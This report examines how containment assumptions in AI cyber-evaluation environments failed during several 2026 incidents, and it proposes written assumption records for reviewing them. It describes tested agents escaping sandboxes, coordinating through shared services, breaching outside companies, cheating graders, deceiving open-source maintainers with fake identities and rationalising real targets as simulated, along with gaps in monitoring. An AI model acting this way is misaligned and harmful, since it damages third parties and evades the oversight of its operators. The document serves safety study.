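# Reviewing the safety assumptions of AI evaluation environments as models grow more capable

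## What a test environment assumes about the model inside it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers run these tests before they release a model, as do outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that examines the most advanced models for risks to the public. Many of the abilities they test for are dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, so the test has to let a model show the ability without doing damage. That depends on the evaluation environment, which consists of the machines, network, tools, prompts and monitoring the model works within. People choose an environment's settings with an existing model in mind, then reuse them for later models. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations or people, in environments that their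 operators had believed were safe.

### A capture-the-flag task on a cyber range

The models in these tests work as agents, which AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described as systems that can make longer-term plans, operate semi-autonomously and use tools. A program called a scaffold connects the model to a computer. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. AISI (2024) gave its early agents a command line, a Python interpreter and the ability to edit files, and added dedicated software for the harder tasks.

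In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on another machine on the network, and the model has to break in and fetch it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model receives a fictional scenario but no prescribed method. Because the flag is the same text every time, a script can grade the attempts, which makes the tests easy to run in large numbers. But a flag fetched by an unintended route gets the same mark as any other unless someone reads the record of the run.

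A single flag tests roughly one skill. To test whether a model can string skills together, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that imitates a real organisation's. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", the goal is to steal data from a company's protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps and nine milestones, which include scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

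Such a test has a scope, a rule that sets which targets, actions and network areas are permitted. Here, the scope is limited to the simulated company, and the model may or may not have the rule in writing. A sandbox is a technical barrier, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which accompanies software the institute shares with other evaluators, describes three types of isolation. Tooling limits restrict the tools and code a model can use, host limits keep it from breaking into the computer that runs the sandbox, and network limits control what it can reach outside, including the internet. An environment can be strict about one type and permissive about another. In AISI's July 2026 tests, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's own systems, but the agents could access the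 public internet.

### Why evaluators loosen the environment

Developers release their models with provider safeguards, which are filters and monitors that block or flag dangerous use. They often switch these off for capability tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cyber evaluations, and AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says the purpose is to bring out the model's underlying capabilities. With the filters on, the score wouldn't show whether an attack failed because the model lacked the skill or because a filter stopped it. The developer needs to know which, because it uses these results to decide what safeguards the released model should have.

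Switching off the filters leaves the model's own training in place. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had kept their safety training, so they could still decline a task. Refusals can also spoil a measurement of capability, because a model's choice to decline a task on one occasion is little evidence of whether it could have done it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often refused the tasks in a different kind of test.

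AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have and because the agents needed to download software, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the environment is offline, the evaluator has to guess beforehand what the model will need, which AISI had found hard to predict when it designed its sandboxes. If the guess is wrong, the attempt fails for lack of a software package, and whoever reads the score may conclude that the model lacks the ability. When a test is meant to reveal a danger early, underestimating the model's ability is a worse error than overestimating it.

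Evaluators accept restrictions that lower scores when the restrictions bring some other benefit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports results under a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. AISI knows that the cap understates what the models can do, but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations run without internet access, and AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. Open internet access was standard in that one branch of testing, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI has since ended the practice.

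Open internet access of this sort is a containment default, meaning a setting that limits, or fails to limit, what a tested model can reach or do, and that stays in force unless someone changes it. Disabled safeguards are another, and Anthropic says that running without them is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A safety assumption is a belief about the model, the environment or the people watching that has to be true for a default to be safe.

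### Four kinds of safety assumption

An evaluator may rely on the model being *unable* to do a certain thing. OpenAI ran its cyber tests in an environment it believed was isolated, except for a service that agents used to install software packages. The environment was isolated only as long as no agent could use that service to get out. In July 2026, as *AI Safety* (2026) recounts, OpenAI reported that agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service and reached the public internet. Evaluators had reason to expect that such assumptions would stop being true. In March 2026, AISI published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can break out of sandboxes, reasoning that more advanced agents might find and exploit weaknesses in them.

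Other defaults rest on the belief that the model would not take certain actions even though it could. This is a belief about propensity, which is how likely a model is to take an action it is able to take. AISI's instructions in July 2026 did not forbid agents from using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models needed such instructions if they had alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, the person in charge of the code, to accept it.

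A model's stated judgment about an attack is weak evidence of its propensity to attack, and so weak support for a containment default. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of its own progress that Mythos 5 had been working from, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 samples out of 25. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said real people would suffer. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers suspect that its better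 record comes partly from noticing that it might be under evaluation.

An evaluator also cannot assume that each new model will behave better than the last. Anthropic saw signs that its newer models responded more appropriately once they had evidence that a target was real, though it treated those signs with caution. But in September 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

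Operators also assume that the environment *is configured as they think it is*. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines, which belonged to an evaluation partner, Irregular, were connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, neither company knew. Careful people can miss such errors. AISI has described a cloud misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers thought routine review was unlikely to have found the problem, which a frontier model found for under £150.

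Finally, an operator may accept some risk in the belief that *someone would notice in time*. That requires the monitoring to register the behaviour, a person to understand the alert, and someone to stop the run. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reconstructs an incident on 27 June 2026 in which OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent probing the network, but the company did not stop the evaluation. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alarm came from general security monitoring because the institute had built nothing to watch the evaluation as it ran.

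These beliefs depend on one another. Once an evaluator gives the model internet access and removes the filters, the belief that the model cannot affect the outside world mostly no longer holds, and safety depends on the model's restraint and the operator's attention. AISI concluded after its incident that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within bounds. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, similarly cautions testers in *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) against relying solely on prompts or built-in model safeguards.

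### How an assumption goes stale

Suppose a team builds a cyber range in 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The team leaves internet access open because such models can do little harm with it. When a new model arrives, the team enters its name in the configuration and starts the runs. The range still has open internet access, though nobody has decided that this is safe for the new model.

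*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two ranges. Such a comparison is useful only if the test stays much the same, so good measurement practice gives evaluators a reason to leave the settings alone during the very period when the models change most.

AISI wrote that it had judged the risk of open internet access in its own test environments acceptable for earlier generations of models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, if a default goes unreviewed for a year, the models tested under it will be able to complete tasks almost six times as long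 as when it was last reviewed. The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were ahead of even that trend.

A model can also become more capable without getting a new name. AISI tested Mythos Preview and then a newer checkpoint, a later version from the same model's training. The first version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower". The newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A rule that required a review only when a model with a new name arrived would have missed this change. Performance on the ranges also rises with the number of tokens a model may use, so a higher token limit can undermine an assumption even if the model stays the same.

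Evaluators test a model before release because they do not yet know what it can do, but they need a safe environment before they can find out. However diligent they are, they have to base their first judgment about containment on earlier models and a guess about how much the new model differs from them.

### Stale assumptions and false ones

The misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests was a different kind of failure, because the assumption that the machines had no internet connection was false regardless of how capable the model was. The earliest incident Anthropic has found dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company discovered it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Checking the connection could have exposed the error on the first day. That check would not have helped AISI, which allowed internet access on purpose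 and needed to review whether doing so still made sense.

Growing capability matters for false assumptions too, because an open connection does no damage until a model uses it. OpenAI's package service arguably belongs in both categories. The belief in complete isolation was false even before the agents found the flaw, but the belief that no agent would find such a flaw may well have been sound for weaker models.

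Some would also count AISI's case among the false assumptions. In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had set no limits on the network, and thought attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" once it had also disabled the filters. On that view, the default was always a poor one. AISI says the trade-off was acceptable for earlier models, which is plausible given how little those models could do. But its account rests partly on the absence of known incidents, and in August 2026 the institute was still auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have overlooked.

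Evaluators lacked a review trigger, which is an event, measurement or date that obliges someone to reconsider a containment default. A capability threshold triggers a review when a model reaches a stated level of ability. A scheduled review is due after a fixed interval, regardless of what anyone has measured. A near-miss report triggers a review when a protection failed or was absent but no serious harm followed.

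## How the defaults failed in the 2026 incidents

Four organisations disclosed incidents: OpenAI on 21 July 2026, Anthropic on 30 July, AISI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. In each case, a model under test had acted against systems or people outside its evaluation environment. AISI had given its models internet access on purpose, but the other three had meant to keep theirs offline. Where the dates are public, the people running the tests took between three days and about seven months to notice.

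### AISI: internet access by design

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts, with open internet access and the providers' safeguards against hacking switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' task was to break into three connected simulated environments, and the prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

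AISI relied on the agents' alignment training to govern how they used the internet, and did not anticipate that they would use it to target real people. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
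| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The shares follow from AISI's published totals, and Anthropic has since confirmed the figure of nine runs in 43. The gap between the two models is less certain than it looks, because one such run in 35 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. In the single GPT-5.6 Sol run, for example, the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. The count of 19 actions is even weaker evidence, because most of them were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

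That agent was the one that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Willison (2026), citing AISI's technical report, notes that the agent seems to have picked the project because it mistakenly believed it was connected to the task. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names.

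Errors in the test may have pushed the agents towards this. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no solution within scope. AISI doubts that these errors are the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI discovered the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began. Its security monitoring had flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. That alert would not have gone off if the agents had used only ordinary connections.

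UK AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) repeated that finding in October. The outcome depended heavily on the people the agent happened to meet. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, to which the agent then briefly had access. AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that human vigilance prevented it rather than any technical barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol made a server carrying attack code reachable from the public internet, but there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

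### Anthropic: a connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's default of running evaluations without provider safeguards was safe only if Irregular's machines were really offline, as the prompts told Claude they were. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

The tests also relied on the assumption that the companies in the scenarios did not exist. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. The firm normally checks such names against real companies and websites, but its check missed a little-known domain. The model's instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, and it attacked only those in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

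Seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, showed that the machines were online:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared a name with its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, hoping that the fictional company's systems would install it.
- An internal research model could not reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others online and broke into one company's application.
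- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The first six of these runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed in July, a rate of about one in 23,500. That is hard to compare with AISI's rate of one in twelve, which comes from attempts on two difficult ranges where the internet connection was always open. Anthropic's total includes every run, across many different tests, in which it thought at the time that Claude could have obtained internet access.

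Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July by searching old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest had happened about three months before, in April. The Opus 4.6 incident went undiscovered for about seven months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

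The incidents caused real but limited harm. Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had found. In its September account, Anthropic added that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5's package was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the vendor's live database.

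### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds the model). It argued that the models had acted, "arguably reasonably", on false information they had been given. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

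On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It said it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it continues the task even when that could cause harm.

The evidence for the new interpretation comes mostly from experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. The researchers showed each output the model had received during the incident, without context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but seldom did so during the task.

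In another test, the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the share was close to zero, even though it had seen more evidence by then that the internet was real.

The researchers also edited the evidence and let the model continue. When they added signs of a real network just before the model committed to the plan, the share of continuations that described the target as possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which the model went ahead stayed close to 45%. But when they added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated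 way to do so.

That last result is consistent with part of the July reading. Mythos 5 might well have held back if the prompt had stated plainly that the model was connected to the real internet. But the July reading also implied that the model would have stopped once it had good reason to think the target was real, and the results of the other edits are evidence against that.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth fit the two readings to different degrees. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. It went ahead far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a misunderstanding explains much of its behaviour. The internal research model stopped unprompted once it realised its target was real, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic in July. But when researchers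 reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, and Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade these experiments, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. A model restarted halfway through a transcript may also continue bad behaviour already in it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and it found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

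AISI's researchers came to a similar view of Mythos 5 from their own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model concluded in its reasoning that nothing was real. An operator who discounts such behaviour will be too ready to trust the next model with an open connection.

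### OpenAI: one shared service

OpenAI ran each attempt at its cyber tests in a separate, isolated container, but all the containers shared the package service, Artifactory, which fetched software from the internet. The provider safeguards were off, as usual. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

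The default depended on the service letting software in and letting nothing out. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and it says in its technical report that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI also assumed that agents working on separate attempts would stay separate.

Both assumptions failed during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared service to reach the internet, and used the same service as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked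 Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days.

As at AISI, very hard tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read the public description of the test and told the others that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

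On 19 July, OpenAI was alerted to agents' activity inside its own network. The agents had reached the internet 11 days earlier and had first run commands on Hugging Face's systems eight days earlier. OpenAI had seen warnings since May and had repaired the service in early July, but had not understood how far the agents had got. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI staff connected the intrusion to the activity in their own network only on 20 July.

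Judging by the public accounts, this case did the most damage of the four. Agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that deliver Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters, and took production credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and misused a customer's application on another cloud platform and an account on a further service. Within OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. The company says none of its customers' data was affected.

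Two later experiments indicate how much the missing protections mattered. When OpenAI ran models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that the reasoning monitors it was running in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then, however, it had used the incident to get better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

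### Meta: the same partner, fewer details

Irregular also tested a Meta model in an environment that was supposed to be offline. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison, said a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* adds that the model exploited a security flaw in an outside service, in a way Meta compared to the earlier cases, and that Meta was still investigating.

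Meta learned of the incident from Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta's statement does not give the date of the test, so it is unknown how long the incident went unnoticed. Meta also has not named the affected company or disclosed whether data was exposed. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* gives the most specific account of the harm. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the affected company's internal systems.

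By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had traced incidents to tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In the OpenAI incident, which was separate from the Hugging Face breach, a model mistook a real website for its fictional target and exploited what seems to have been a basic weakness. Google became the fourth on 18 September, when it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. Google had known since July but had not considered disclosure necessary because the model did no harm and ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

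Irregular maintains that the disclosures after 30 July were not materially separate incidents, and that the underlying issue came from a single evaluation scenario. That fits the cases in which a model attacked the company with the matching name. It fits less well with Anthropic's full account, in which the three incidents disclosed in July each involved a different scenario but all involved the open connection.

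### Which assumptions had gone stale

AISI's test is the clearest case of a stale assumption, but it also contained a false one. AISI assumed that its prompts described a task the agents could solve within scope, and in some runs the prompts did not.

In the tests at Irregular, it was false that the target company was fictional and that the machines were offline. The assumption that a company is fictional can also be true at first and become false later, even if the models don't change. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so a name that belongs to nobody when an engineer picks it may belong to someone a year later.

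An older belief may help explain why nobody checked the connection more carefully. Anthropic observed in July that a range containing only fictional companies looks low-risk. That view was reasonable when models could do little with an accidental connection. Irregular says that by 2026, most frontier models could easily have exploited the real website because it lacked several common security practices.

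OpenAI's assumption that separate attempts would stay separate looks clearly stale, whereas its belief that the sandbox was isolated was arguably both stale and false. A shared package service is only a convenience until agents think of leaving messages in it. OpenAI suspects that its models picked up the habit from being trained to work in teams, then carried it over to tasks where it had given them no way to communicate. AISI's agents did much the same through GitHub. Neither organisation had planned for agents in different runs to help one another.

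Meta's case belongs with the other Irregular tests, as a false assumption, if its brief statement is accurate.

### The dispute over a common cause

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's models had accidental connections, and AISI opened the connection on purpose. Martin said "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored" and that tests should not be run without monitoring.

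The long delays support him, as does OpenAI's estimate that its reasoning monitors would have caught the agents in time. Anthropic and AISI have both said that monitoring the evaluations as they ran would have helped. But monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts, and OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

Monitoring a hacking test is also harder than Martin's remark suggests. Attacking is the task, so the logs are full of attacks, and Irregular says that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions. The incidents it found occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitors made the same mistake. Its monitors that block actions as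 they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Speed matters because AISI needed up to an hour to shut everything down after its alert, and Mythos 5's package had run on 15 systems within about an hour of publication.

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that would probably have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But capability tests usually have to run without such filters, which leaves only containment and monitoring to prevent harm.

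Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, defends AISI's test design as "good science and reasonable practice". He agrees with Martin that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. His position conflicts only partly with Willison's criticism of the open connection, because a realistic test may well need internet access but not access to every site.

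Hobbhahn also thinks that the environments are only part of the problem. Agents from several developers repeatedly took routes that their operators had not authorised, and he doubts that one company's training explains this, given how much money the labs would gain by fixing it. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises the role of the people who set up the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said, and she worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents.

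Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all reported incidents from tests run by Irregular, so their disclosures are not four independent cases of bad containment. They are better evidence about the models, because separately trained systems from all four developers broke into real organisations when they had the chance. However, Google says Gemini stopped each time it worked out that a company was real, whereas Opus 4.7 worked this out in all four of its runs and carried on.

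## Writing the assumptions down so that they can be checked

To revisit a judgement, as AISI did too late with open internet access, people need to know that someone made it, which models it covered and what evidence supported it. A review therefore starts from a written record with one entry for each containment default. Each entry gives:

- the default and the safety assumption that makes it acceptable
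- the evidence for the assumption
- the models the approval covers
- an owner, meaning a named person who has to act on the entry
- an observation that would refute the assumption
- a condition under which the approval expires

A refuting observation shows that the assumption is false. An expiry condition ends the approval when the old evidence may no longer apply, for instance when a new model arrives, even if nobody has shown that the assumption is false.

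### Signposts

The idea of planning from a list of assumptions comes from RAND, an American research institute that developed it for the US Army. The Army had been planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from the assumptions that an existing plan relies on. An assumption is important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

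For each assumption that is important and vulnerable, planners define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that its vulnerability is changing. They also choose shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform on the assumption that gas prices would hold up. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners reasoned that the limit might end if reformers came to power in Moscow, so they identified likely reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser in 1985, the limit was still in force, and Shell had an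 early warning that it might end.

The refuting observation in a containment record should likewise give warning before the damage occurs. But RAND designed the method for slower changes than those in AI. It also works better on plans than on current operations, which Dewar and colleagues say are often a mixture of old plans and ad hoc adjustments. Many test environments are like that, and possibly nobody remembers the reasons for their settings.

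### Checks and responses agreed in advance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, adapted RAND's idea to systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Whoever sets up an indicator has to write down the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it has failed. Leveson wants the response settled beforehand because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news. Someone outside the project may also need to do the checking. Both points apply to the owner of a containment default, who may have to stop a test that colleagues want to finish.

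One of Leveson's examples is the collision-avoidance system on airliners. Its designers assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They thought traffic might reach that level by 1990 and would not go above it for the next 20 years. Anyone can compare that figure with actual traffic and tell from the date when the forecast ends. Many of the system's calculations depend on the figure, so engineers know what to recalculate if the figure changes.

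Leveson avoids estimating how likely an assumption is to fail, because such estimates have a poor record. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would have one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Leveson asks only whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, it is a candidate for monitoring, however unlikely failure seems.

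This question does little to narrow the list for AI models, because almost any assumption about what a capable model cannot or will not do could plausibly fail. Leveson's other criterion, how severe the harm would be if the assumption failed, is more useful for deciding what to check first. Her method also relies on engineers knowing how the system is supposed to work, but nobody writes a specification of everything a trained model will be able to do.

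### Arguments that need renewing

Regulated industries often set out their assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

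Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases for advanced AI deal mostly with deployment and contain little about development. This gap is a problem for evaluators because they run many of their tests before deployment. A safety case may therefore rely on a test's results without covering the danger of running the test.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind extended the conclusion to the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. The argument depended on the models lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers point out that the company would be working to add some of them during those months because they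 also make a better product. They recommend that a safety case state the model versions, uses and capability levels beyond which it no longer holds, and a containment record needs the same limits.

Makers of self-driving vehicles have a more developed way to keep a safety case current. The UL 4600 standard requires them to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. If the measurement crosses the threshold, engineers must treat the claim as false. A claim can also be false even though its measurement has not crossed the threshold. The standard does not let companies rely only on lagging indicators, which record accidents and other events after they happen. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement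 and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use such measurements to revise the underlying estimate of risk, with autonomous aircraft taxiing as their example.

These methods suit products that supply data for years, but an evaluator may run a model only a few dozen times before its successor arrives. AI researchers accept the general principle, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as a continuing process. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves to future work the question of how to use monitoring data to update confidence. Some developers have not yet written their assumptions down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for not spelling out the many assumptions it acknowledges its safety cases need.

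### An entry for open internet access

AISI has only outlined its original reasoning about internet access, so the wording of these entries is illustrative. The first is for a model from 2024, and the second is for one about as capable as Claude Mythos 5.

| Field | Model from 2024 | Model as capable as Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Open internet access, provider safeguards off | Downloads from approved software sources only, provider safeguards off |
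| Safety assumption | The model cannot complete an attack on a real organisation, even if it tries | The model cannot reach any outside system except the approved sources, even if it tries |
| Evidence | It fails most tasks above beginner level and has never completed a cyber range | Before the first run, engineers tried to reach other addresses from the test machines and failed |
| Models covered | Two named models, at a stated token limit | One named checkpoint, at a stated token limit |
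| Owner | The head of the cyber-range team | A security engineer who does not need the test results |
| Refuting observation | Any model completes a cyber range from start to finish | A test machine connects to any other address, or someone finds a flaw in the download service |
| Action if refuted | Close the connection until someone has approved a new entry | Stop all runs and disconnect the machines |
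| Expiry | A new model or checkpoint, a higher token limit, or a fixed date | The same, or any change to the network or the approved sources |

The 2024 entry was reasonable for its time, but AISI's own results would have refuted it before the July 2026 runs began, because Claude Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones. That depends on the author having chosen a good signpost, which is easier in hindsight. If the only signpost had been "an agent attacks an outside organisation", the entry would have stood until the incident.

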